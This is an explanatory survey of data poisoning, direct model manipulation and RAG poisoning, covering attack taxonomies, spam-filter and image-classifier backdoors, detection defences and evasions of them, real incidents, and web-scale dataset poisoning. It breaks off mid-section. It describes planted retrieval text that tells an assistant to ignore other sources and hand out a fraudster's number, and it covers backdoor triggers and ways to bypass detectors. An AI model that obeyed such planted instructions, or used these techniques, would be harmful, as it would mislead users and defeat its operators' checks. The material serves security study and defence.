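# Data poisoning, model manipulation and RAG poisoning: how these attacks on AI systems work and what protects against them

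## Three places to attack an AI system: its training data, its weights and files, and the documents it looks up

Modern AI systems such as spam filters and chatbots get most of their behaviour from data, not from rules that people write. A training program goes through many examples and adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit the examples. Many systems also search a collection of documents before they answer. An attacker who can tamper with the examples, the numbers or the documents can change what the system does without changing the program code around the model.

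That gives three kinds of attack. Training-data poisoning means adding or altering examples in the data a model learns from, so that the model misbehaves. Direct model manipulation means changing a finished model's weights, structure or files without going through its original training data. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages and gives them to a language model as context for its answer. RAG poisoning means planting documents in the collection that the system searches. Work on poisoned training data goes back to the spam filters of 2004, while research on RAG poisoning began only around 2023.

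### One chatbot, from web text to answer

Suppose an appliance shop wants a chatbot to answer questions about warranties and refunds. A fraudster wants the chatbot to give customers a phone number he controls instead of the shop's refund line.

The shop almost certainly uses a language model from a developer rather than training its own from scratch. The developer built the model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, much of it from the open web. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion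 tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. No team of reviewers can read that much, so the fraudster can put pages with his number on sites that the developer is likely to collect, hoping they end up in the training data.

The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. People write sample answers for the model to imitate, and other people compare pairs of answers, which gives the developer a reward signal for further training. These datasets are much smaller and more carefully made, but developers may deliberately gather them from many people, any of whom could be hostile. The shop may also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on old customer chats, which could include the fraudster's.

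A trained model is stored as one or more files, which hold the weights, a description of the network's structure and often supporting material, such as the template that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. Anyone can download, change and republish the files of an open-weight model. This gives the fraudster his second way in. He alters a copy so that it gives out his number, uploads it under a plausible name and waits for the shop's technician to choose it. If the shop instead rents access to a model on the developer's servers, it never handles the files, and the developer has to protect them.

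The shop then deploys the model behind a chat window and adds a system prompt, a standing instruction about the bot's job and tone. In most products, the weights stay fixed after this point.

A model with fixed weights has no information about this month's refund policy, so the shop adds retrieval. Software splits the shop's manuals, policies and support pages into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The passages and their embeddings make up the knowledge base. The retriever computes an embedding *q* for a customer's question and compares it with the embedding *d* of every passage. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, *q·d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The retriever pastes the few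 passages with the best scores, say five, into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer from that combined text.

The fraudster can attack the third place, the knowledge base, without any contact with the model. He needs to get a page into it, perhaps through a product review, a supplier's PDF or a support ticket that the shop indexes automatically. For the attack to work, the retriever must then rank his passage among the top five, and the model must use it over the genuine passages beside it.

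### The three classes compared

An attacker can download a finished model, fine-tune it on bad examples and republish it. This counts as direct model manipulation, even though the bad examples changed the model, because the attacker ran the training and passed on the altered model. An attack counts as training-data poisoning when the victim, or the victim's supplier, unknowingly trains on the attacker's examples.

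| | Training-data poisoning | Direct model manipulation | RAG poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access the attacker needs** | A way to get examples into a dataset that someone else will train on | The model's files or weights, or a place from which victims download them | A way to get text into something the system indexes |
| **When it takes effect** | After the next training run on that data | When the victim loads the altered model | Once the system has indexed the document and a question retrieves it |
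| **Who is affected** | Users of every model that learned from the data | Users of every system that runs the altered copy | Users whose questions retrieve the document |
| **How long it lasts** | For the life of the model, and into later models that reuse the data | As long as the altered copy stays in use | As long as the document stays in the index and ranks high enough |
| **What removes it** | Retraining on clean data | Replacing the model with a trustworthy copy | Deleting the document and its copies |

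Deleting poisoned examples from a dataset does not fix a model that has already learned from them, and retraining helps only if someone has worked out which examples were bad. A little further training on good data may not fix the model either. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden behaviour in a pretrained model persisted through a downstream user's fine-tuning, and others in which it persisted through additional safety training. To replace a model, the shop needs a copy whose provenance it can check. Provenance is a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it.

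RAG poisoning is the easiest of the three attacks to undo and the quickest to carry out. After planting a document, a fraudster can test it by asking the chatbot a question the same afternoon. If he poisons pretraining data instead, he may wait months for a new model and has no good way of knowing whether his pages made it into the dataset.

### Making a system worse, changing one answer, planting a backdoor

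Some attackers just want the system to work badly. A rival of the shop might fill the bot's training chats with nonsense until the bot becomes useless. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning. It is the easiest kind to notice, because the damage shows up in any reasonable test and in customers' complaints.

The fraudster has a narrower goal: he wants the bot to give a false answer to "What is the refund number?" and answer everything else as before. This is targeted poisoning, which changes the outputs for a small set of chosen inputs. The bot's average quality barely changes, but real people ask this question, and a tester who asks it will see the wrong number.

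A backdoor avoids even that exposure. It is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, pattern or situation. The payload is what the attacker makes the system do in response. Suppose the bot gives the correct refund number to everyone except customers whose message contains the made-up reference "QX-7 amber". The fraudster then sends emails telling people to paste this reference into the shop's chat window. The shop's staff have never seen the phrase, so they get correct answers.

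Ordinary accuracy tests miss this for a reason that has little to do with their quality. Write *f* for the clean model, *f′* for the backdoored one, *x* for an ordinary question and *t* for the trigger. The attacker aims for

- *f′(x)* = *f(x)* on ordinary questions,
- *f′(x + t)* = payload when the trigger is present.

An accuracy test measures the share of correct answers over a sample of questions. If a fraction *p* of the sample contains the trigger, the backdoor can lower the score by at most *p*, and *p* is zero if the trigger is a phrase that nobody uses. Making the test bigger hardly helps. Even if the trigger appeared by chance in one question per million, a test of 10,000 questions would have about a 1% chance of including it, and one wrong answer in 10,000 looks like any other mistake. The tester also can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows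 about 125 trillion three-word phrases.

A backdoor shows up in the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the system does what the attacker wants. Measuring this rate requires knowing the trigger, so it is much easier for researchers who planted the backdoor themselves than for a company that suspects its model has one. Studies also count success differently. One may require an exact target phrase while another accepts any answer that a judge rates as harmful, so their percentages are comparable only if they use similar counting rules.

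Attackers can pursue the same three aims with RAG poisoning. A planted page can make answers worse in general or make one particular answer false. It can also work much like a backdoor, without any change to the model, if the retriever picks it only for questions that contain some unusual word.

### How MITRE, NIST and OWASP draw the lines

Security teams mostly encounter these attacks through shared catalogues, which classify them in different ways. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, publishes *ATLAS* (2026), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. *ATLAS* gives each technique an identifier and one of three evidence levels. Roughly, Feasible means the attack should work, Demonstrated means somebody has shown it working, and Realized means real attackers have used it. These are the relevant entries in the July 2026 edition.

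| Entry | Evidence level | Added | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Realized | May 2021 | Adding, removing or changing training samples, labels or feedback |
| AML.T0018 Manipulate AI Model | Realized | May 2021 | Changing a model or the components that come with it |
| AML.T0018.000 Poison AI Model | Demonstrated | May 2021 | Changing the weights, by editing or by further training |
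| AML.T0018.001 Modify AI Model Architecture | Demonstrated | May 2021 | Adding or removing layers or processing steps |
| AML.T0018.002 Embed Malware | Realized | April 2025 | Putting malicious code in a model file |
| AML.T0018.003 Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Demonstrated | July 2026 | Changing the templates and settings that build the model's input |
| AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning | Demonstrated | March 2025 | Placing malicious content where a RAG system indexes it |
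| AML.T0080 AI Agent Context Poisoning | Demonstrated | September 2025 | Planting lasting instructions in an agent's memory or chat thread |

Older documents list the first entry as "Poison Training Data". One incident can fall under both this entry and Poison AI Model, because MITRE counts training on poisoned data as one way to produce a poisoned model.

Manipulate AI Model has the evidence level Realized as a whole, but only one of its four sub-techniques, Embed Malware, is at that level. In Embed Malware, the harm comes from conventional code that runs when someone opens the file. Altered weights are at the Demonstrated level. Training Data Poisoning is also Realized, but the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involve an early chatbot, email spam filters and a malware classification service, all of which kept learning from new input after release. None of these cases is an attack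 on the pretraining of a large language model. The levels also don't measure how often an attack happens or how much damage it does.

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots. For generative systems, it also lists four capabilities an attacker may have. Control of training data allows data poisoning, control of the model allows model poisoning, and control of resources the model reads while running allows indirect prompt injection. The fourth is query access, which any chatbot user has. NIST has no separate class for RAG poisoning and lists "knowledge base poisoning" as a technique of indirect prompt injection. Its definition of model poisoning is slightly broader than tampering with a finished file, since it includes attacks on federated learning, where many participants send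 updates to a shared model and a dishonest one can send a harmful update.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose "Top 10" lists are a common starting point for software developers. Its current list for language-model applications, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), was published in August and combines the first two kinds of attack in its fifth entry, Data and Model Poisoning. Documents planted for retrieval belong mainly to the ninth entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* summarises as RAG pipelines that leak data between customers or take in poisoned documents. These categories overlap. In the previous edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* already included manipulated "embedding data" alongside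 pretraining and fine-tuning data. A tampered model download may also count under the fourth entry, Supply Chain.

Both poisoning entries fell one place from the 2025 list, but the drop is weak evidence about how dangerous poisoning is. A vote of practitioners made up three-quarters of the ranking, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the application-security company Invicti. The other quarter came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These databases don't include poisoned models that nobody has noticed.

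### Planted documents and prompt injection

Prompt injection ranks first on the OWASP list and is regularly confused with RAG poisoning because the two overlap. A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction sits in an email, web page or document that the model reads for a user, who is often the victim.

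RAG poisoning means planting text in the knowledge base an AI system searches. If that text gives the model instructions, the attack is also indirect prompt injection. The fraudster could plant a page falsely stating that the shop's refund line has moved to a new number, which is only RAG poisoning because the page contains no instruction. If the page tells the assistant to ignore other sources and give his number to anyone who asks about refunds, the attack is both, whether or not the page also includes the false notice. If he instead emails a command to an employee whose AI assistant opens the message directly, he has carried out indirect prompt injection without poisoning any knowledge base.

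According to MITRE's RAG Poisoning entry, planted text may contain false information, malicious instructions or false RAG entries. A false entry is text inside one document that imitates the format of another, so that the model treats a paragraph of a customer's review, for example, as a separate policy document with its own title, author and date. Nobody can delete the fake document directly, because it is not a separate item in the database. If an agent keeps notes between conversations, an attacker can also plant instructions in those notes, where they can outlast the document that delivered them.

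A filter that looks for commands addressed to the model may catch the page with an instruction to ignore other sources. It will miss the notice about the new refund number, which contains no commands and looks like any other notice about refunds. To catch that one, the shop has to check who wrote the page or compare the number with its own records.

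## Poisoned training data before language models, 2004–2020

Spam filters were among the first learning systems to get much of their training data from their opponents. A statistical filter counts how often each word appears in a user's spam and in their legitimate mail ("ham"), then combines the counts for the words in a new message into a spam score. Spam changes from month to month, so the filter has to keep learning from new mail, and spammers write much of it.

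In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) revisited two attacks on the POPFile filter that he had presented at MIT in 2004. In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the other, he sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with a hidden remote image that reported back if the message arrived. Using a second filter trained on those reports, he found a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile. Blocking remote images in emails was enough to stop the second attack.

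People called such tricks "Bayesian poisoning", but both attacks disguise a message at the moment of filtering rather than plant bad training data. Researchers now call this evasion. Graham-Cumming also described a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd tampered with the training data itself. They added common English words to the spam that a filter learned from, which made ordinary words look suspicious. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

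Graham-Cumming then tried to push a filter in the other direction, so that it would let spam through. His test filter retrained itself on every message, using its own verdict as the label. Such filters often estimate a word's spam probability as the number of spam messages containing it divided by the total number of spam messages. He flooded the filter with spam messages that each contained only a random eight-letter string. Each string was new, so the flood raised the total without raising the count for any real spam word, which slightly lowered the estimated spam probability of every real spam word. After 341,700 of these messages, the filter's catch rate had dropped from 99.80% to just under 97%, and 101 of 3,417 real spam messages had got through, or one for about every 3,400 decoys. He concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

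### The dictionary attack

Two years later, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found an attack that took much less effort. They aimed to make a filter block so much legitimate mail that its owner would switch it off. They attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, by sending it emails that contained an entire dictionary.

SpamBayes starts from this score for each word *w*:

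*P(w)* = *H·s(w)* / (*H·s(w)* + *S·h(w)*)

Here *S* and *H* are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and *s(w)* and *h(w)* are the numbers of each that contain the word. If the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, a word that appears in 5 of the spam and 50 of the ham has a score of 0.09, which is strong evidence of ham. After 101 dictionary emails, the word is in 106 spam messages and its score is 0.68. A common word that was in 100 spam and 1,000 ham messages rises only from 0.09 to 0.16. The attack therefore works mainly through less common words, some of which appear in most emails.

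Adding 101 attack emails filled with words from Usenet discussion groups, about 1% of the training set, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. Nelson and colleagues don't specify whether the 36% includes messages that SpamBayes marked "unsure" rather than spam. The Usenet word list did more damage than a standard English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. The 1% figure somewhat understates the attack's size, though. At 2% of messages, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set, so a defender who looked at message length would have noticed something odd.

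Someone checking the labels would have found nothing wrong. The attack emails went into training as spam, and they were spam.

A second version of the attack targets one email that the victim expects. For example, a contractor could try to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer by sending the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. The attack was tested on 20 target emails, with 300 attack emails added to a 5,000-message inbox. Guessing 30% of each target's words was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

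Nelson and colleagues' main defence was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each message before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw a small training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50.
2. Train the filter once with the candidate message and once without it.
3. Compare the errors on the validation set, and average the difference over five such draws.
4. Discard the candidate if it does too much harm.

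Each dictionary email reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between these values caught all the dictionary emails and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages tested. RONI failed against the attack on a single expected email because that attack affects a message that has not arrived yet and so can't be in the validation set. Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds to the shifted scores. This kept ham out of the spam folder but left almost all the spam marked "unsure".

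### Choosing the best poison

An attacker can calculate what to plant. Suppose a simpler filter gives each message one score and blocks those above a threshold, set midway between the average score of legitimate mail and the average score of spam. Eight legitimate messages average 2 and eight spam messages average 8, so the threshold is 5. The attacker gets two messages with a score of 18 into the training set, labelled legitimate. The legitimate average rises to (16 + 36) / 10 = 5.2, and the threshold moves to (5.2 + 8) / 2 = 6.6. A spam message with a score of 6, which the filter used to block, now passes.

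The attacker could have worked this out in advance. To get the threshold above 6, he has to raise the legitimate average above 4. With *m* planted messages of score *s*, this requires *m*(*s* − 4) > 16, so he needs either two messages that each score above 12 or one that scores above 20.

This is a two-level optimisation. The attacker picks the poison *P*, the victim trains on the clean data *D* together with *P*, and the attacker judges the result by the trained model's errors on some set *V* that he cares about:

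maximise over *P*:  *L*(*θ\**(*P*); *V*)

where *θ\**(*P*) is the *θ* that minimises *L*(*θ*; *D* ∪ *P*)

*L* measures error, and *θ* stands for the learned parameters, such as a threshold or a network's weights. For a targeted attack, *V* can be a single input paired with the wrong label the attacker wants the model to give it. The inner line makes the problem hard because every change to the poison changes the trained model, so in principle the attacker has to retrain to see the effect.

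For the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws the boundary with the widest possible margin between two classes, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a way to predict that change. Their attack adds one point *x* with a fixed false label and maximises

*L*(*x*) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − *yₖ f*ₓ(*xₖ*))

over a set of validation examples *xₖ* with true labels *yₖ* = ±1. *f*ₓ is the SVM trained with the planted point included. An example adds nothing to the sum if it lies on the correct side of the boundary with room to spare, and adds more the further it falls on the wrong side.

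The attacker starts by copying a real example and flipping its label. As he moves this point, the trained SVM changes smoothly, as long as no training example switches between lying on the margin, inside it or safely beyond it. He can therefore compute which direction increases the SVM's error fastest. He moves the point a small step in that direction, updates the SVM and repeats until the error stops growing.

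Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images per test. In the runs they showed, a single planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than mislabelling an image did. The changes made visual sense, as when an image of a 7 planted with the label "1" gradually lost its slanted foot and came to look more like a 1. The attacker in this test knew the whole training set, which Biggio and colleagues called generally unrealistic. One image among 100 also affects a model far more than one among a million.

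The same kind of calculation can help an attacker evade a filter that removes unusual training examples. In the simple spam filter above, a defender could reject any message with a score over 10. The attacker could then plant three messages with a score of exactly 10, which would move the threshold to about 6.1. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) evaded several real outlier filters by adding to their calculation the condition that the poison must pass them. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

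### BadNets: backdoors in image classifiers

All these attacks on overall accuracy raise the error rate, so a victim can notice them. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, instead used poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. They stamped a small pattern on some of the training images, changed those images' labels to a target of their choice, and trained a neural network on the altered and unaltered images together. The stamp predicts the target label more reliably than anything else in the stamped images, so the network learns to rely on it.

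On handwritten digits, the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of stamped test images, and its accuracy on clean images barely changed. In a detector for US traffic signs, the trigger was a small sticker, and the network classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then retrained the network to classify Swedish signs. The trigger no longer produced a chosen label but still lowered accuracy by 25% on average.

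In the *BadNets* scenario, an attacker such as a dishonest contractor carries out all of the training and delivers the finished model, so this counts as direct model manipulation. The buyer never sees the training data and therefore has to look for the backdoor in the model itself.

Fine-pruning, by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), removes some of the network's neurons, the small units that respond to features of the input. The buyer runs clean images through the network and removes the neurons that hardly respond, because a backdoor often uses neurons that clean images leave idle. He then trains the pruned network a little more on clean images. Liu and colleagues also designed a counterattack, in which the attacker prunes the idle neurons first, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and puts the idle ones back as decoys. The buyer's pruning then removes only the decoys, which is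 why the extra training matters. In the best cases, the two steps together cut the attack success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. On traffic signs, however, more than a quarter of the attacks still worked.

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), searches for the trigger. In a backdoored network, a small stamp is enough to turn any image into the target class, while reaching any other class should take much larger changes. For each label *y*, the defender looks for a mask *m*, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern *Δ* to put there:

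minimise over *m*, *Δ*:  loss(*f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m·Δ*), *y*) + *λ*‖*m*‖₁

The first term rewards patterns that turn clean images *x* into class *y*, and the second penalises large masks. The defender compares mask sizes across all labels. If most labels need about 80 pixels and one needs 15, that one is suspect. Wang and colleagues divide each mask's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, and flag a label if the result is above 2 and its mask is unusually small. The defender can then stamp the recovered pattern on clean images, keep their correct labels and train the network to ignore it. This brought attack success below 7% in their tests.

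Fine-pruning and *Neural Cleanse* both need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list these as the usual requirements for defences applied after training. *Neural Cleanse*'s search also relies on changing an image's pixel values gradually, so scanners for language models, whose inputs are separate words, needed other methods.

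*Neural Cleanse* assumes that one small pattern triggers the backdoor in images of every class. Wang and colleagues found that detection got worse as triggers got larger. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a backdoor whose trigger changes the answer only for images from one chosen class. They also added training images from other classes that carried the trigger but had correct labels, so that the network would learn to ignore the trigger in those classes. *Neural Cleanse* missed this backdoor because no small pattern activated it in every class.

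### Backdoors from a few dozen images

An attacker doesn't need to control the training to plant a backdoor. Xinyun Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who could add some images to a face-recognition dataset but knew neither the rest of the data nor the model. One of their methods blends a faint trigger image *k* into a photo *x*:

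*x′* = *α·k* + (1 − *α*)·*x*

A small *α* makes the trigger hard to see in the planted images, and the attacker can use a stronger version later. Another method adds a pair of glasses to the face. With about 50 planted images in a dataset of roughly 600,000, the model assigned the attacker's chosen identity to more than 90% of test photos with the trigger.

In this scenario the victim does hold the training data and can search it for the planted images. Two defences from 2018 use the network's internal representation of each image, which is the list of numbers in the last layer before the output. The planted photos have the target's label, but the network classifies them by the trigger rather than the face, so their representations should differ from those of the target's real photos.

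Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which a class varies most. The defender trains on the suspect data, collects the representations *R*(*xᵢ*) of all images with a given label and subtracts their average *R̄*. He then finds the direction *v* of greatest variation (the top singular vector) and gives each image the score

*τᵢ* = ((*R*(*xᵢ*) − *R̄*)·*v*)²

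If the planted images differ enough from the rest, this direction runs from one group to the other, and the planted images get the highest scores. The defender takes the largest number of poisoned images he expects, removes 1.5 times that many images, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the model. This almost completely removed most of the backdoors in the tests. The method requires an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and it also discards some good ones.

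Activation clustering, by Bryant Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), uses a standard clustering algorithm to split each class's representations into two groups. A clean class tends to split roughly in half, while a poisoned one tends to split into a large group of real images and a smaller group of planted ones. To check a suspicious group, the defender trains a new model without it and uses that model to classify the removed images. If the model assigns most of them to another class, their labels were probably false.

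Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, defeated both methods, and neuron pruning too. They trained a second network to tell clean and triggered images apart by their representations, and trained the main network to fool it, until the representations overlapped. Only someone who runs the training can do this, so the result doesn't show that the defences fail against someone who can only plant 50 photos. But attackers who can only add data can also evade these defences. The class-specific trigger from *Demon in the Variant* got past activation clustering. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, evaded both clustering and spectral signatures by adding triggered images with correct labels and using a weaker trigger in training than in the attack.

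### Clean-label poisoning

The photos in Chen and colleagues' attack have false labels, and a careful reviewer might notice that a face belongs to someone else. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs!*, removed this clue. Their attacker wants a network to misclassify one particular image *t*, say a photo of a fish that should come out as a dog. He takes an ordinary photo *b* of a dog and looks for a poison image *p*:

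*p* = the *x* that minimises ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's internal representation of *x*. The first term pulls the poison's representation towards the fish's, and the second keeps the poison's pixels close to the dog photo's. This is a feature collision, in which two images that look different to a person have nearly the same representation. A reviewer sees a dog and correctly labels the image "dog". When the victim trains on it, the decision boundary shifts to put its representation on the dog side, and the network then classifies the nearby fish photo as a dog too. The attacker does not alter the fish photo or add a trigger to it.

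Checking labels can't stop this because no label is wrong. The attacker exploits the difference between the pixels a reviewer sees and the representation the classifier uses. The attacker doesn't need to label anything either, and could just put the photo online and wait for someone else to collect and label it.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack against a common shortcut, in which the victim trains only the last layer of a pretrained network. One poisoned photo among about 1,800 training images made the network give the target image the attacker's label in all 1,099 attempts. The attack was much less effective when the victim trained the whole network, because training then changed *f* and could separate the poison from the target again. The attackers had to blend a faint copy of the target into about 50 poison images, and succeeded around 60% of the time on one pair of classes.

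The perfect score therefore depends heavily on the network being fixed and on the attacker knowing it. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) retested several poisoning attacks under the same conditions and found that their success rates were quite sensitive to the setup. Many did much worse in more realistic tests.

### Partition-and-vote certificates

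Defences that look for the traces of known attacks tend to fail once someone designs an attack that leaves different traces. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, instead limited the effect any planted example could have, whatever it looked like.

The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. A hash, a fixed calculation on an example's content, assigns each example to a part, so adding one example doesn't move the others. Each planted example then affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote.

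Suppose class *a* wins with *nₐ* votes. Each changed vote can take one from *a* and give it to a rival *b*, which shrinks the lead by two. The answer for this input can't change as long as the attacker adds or removes at most

*r* = ⌊(*nₐ* − *n_b* − *e*) / 2⌋

examples, where *b* is the rival for which this number is smallest and *e* is 1 if *b* would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With a vote of 31 to 12, *r* is 9, and nine planted examples can bring the vote to 22 to 21 at worst. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, one removal and one addition. The proof needs no assumption about labels, triggers or what the attacker knows, so it covers clean-label attacks too.

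Accuracy falls because each model sees only a small part of the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, splitting the data into 50 parts gave an accuracy of about 70%, while ordinary networks trained on the whole set exceed 90%. For half of the test images, the certificate covered at least nine insertions, or 0.018% of the training set. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to about 56% and the median certificate to five insertions, because the models, each trained on only 200 images, disagreed too often to produce large majorities. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, so 3,000 parts kept about 93% accuracy and certified half of the test images against more than 500 insertions.

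On CIFAR-10, this defense would stop a single poisoned photo from changing the result for most images, but it wouldn't cover an attack with 50. Few companies would give up 20 points of accuracy for that protection. The idea has since been applied to retrieval systems, where the votes come from separate passages.

### Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal

Nearly all the results so far come from researchers attacking their own systems. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes classifiers as natural targets if they keep retraining on data they collect in use. Among the real cases mentioned earlier, the chatbot, the spam filter and the malware service fit this description.

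On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours, after it started posting abuse. MITRE attributes the incident to a coordinated effort by users of the forum 4chan and classifies it as training-data poisoning. The posts and the shutdown are well documented, but how the attack worked is less clear. According to MITRE, the attackers used a "repeat after me" command that made Tay repeat whatever they typed. A bot can do that without learning anything, so a screenshot of a repeated slur is not evidence of poisoning. MITRE also says that Tay later produced such language unprompted to other users, which suggests learning. In its public apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not explain what the vulnerability was.

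The Gmail case more closely matches the simple filter with the moving threshold. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that spammer groups regularly report large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein had access to the data, so his first-hand account is good evidence that real attackers try label poisoning at scale. But it comes only from the defender and doesn't measure how much extra spam got through.

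The VirusTotal case is the weakest of the three. VirusTotal is a service that runs uploaded files through many antivirus products and shares the results with security companies. In an incident that MITRE dates to 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a tool called metame to produce many variants of one file and had uploaded them within a short period. The variants had identical compile times and shared 74% to 98% of their code. Several antivirus vendors began to classify them as that ransomware, although many of them wouldn't run. MITRE concludes that the files poisoned the data used by the vendors' models, but it lists no references for the case and names no attacker. It also doesn't report that any product became worse at detecting real malware. The uploads may well have been poisoning, but they could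 also have been someone's test of how well antivirus products recognise altered files.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since shown in experiments that poisoning through such platforms can work. They got antivirus products to flag harmless software as malware by adding small malicious-looking patterns to it. A company that uses those verdicts to train its own malware detector is then training it on false labels, even though the attacker never had access to the company's dataset.

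## Getting poisoned data into datasets collected from the web, 2021–2026

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker's examples are already in the training set. This makes the damage easy to measure but leaves out how the examples get there. A developer collects billions of images or pages from the web, and an outsider usually can't tell which ones. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to get planted content into a dataset almost on demand. Earlier experiments had shown that poisoning 0.01% of an uncurated dataset could be enough for an attack to work, so the attacker didn't need to reach much of it.

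### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets contain web addresses instead of images. LAION-400M, released in 2021, is a list of about 400 million addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who trains on it has to download the images from those addresses, perhaps years later, and may get a different image from the one the publisher saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

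The easiest way to control an address is to buy its domain name. Website owners rent these names, and some stop paying. An attacker can register an expired domain and put any image at the old address, but can't change the caption, which is in the published list.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for expired domains that were for sale. They bought six of these domains per dataset and logged who tried to download the missing images.

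| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

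Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, the domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already for sale. For LAION-400M, $60 a year would have bought the domains hosting 0.01% of the dataset, or about 41,000 images. The logs recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

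Carlini and colleagues then tested whether an attacker who can't change the captions can still poison CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text. They picked a word such as "apple" and found 1,000 captions containing it whose images were on domains for sale. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture. A model trained on this copy classified the picture as an apple. The attack worked for six of the ten words they tried, although each attempt changed only 0.00025% of the dataset. A similar attack made a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe in nine of ten cases.

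### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers remove most vandalism quickly. Developers usually use official snapshots instead of copying the live site, and at the time of the study Wikipedia produced these on the 1st and 20th of each month. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker times an edit so that a false sentence is on the page when the snapshot program copies it. The sentence then stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page five minutes later.

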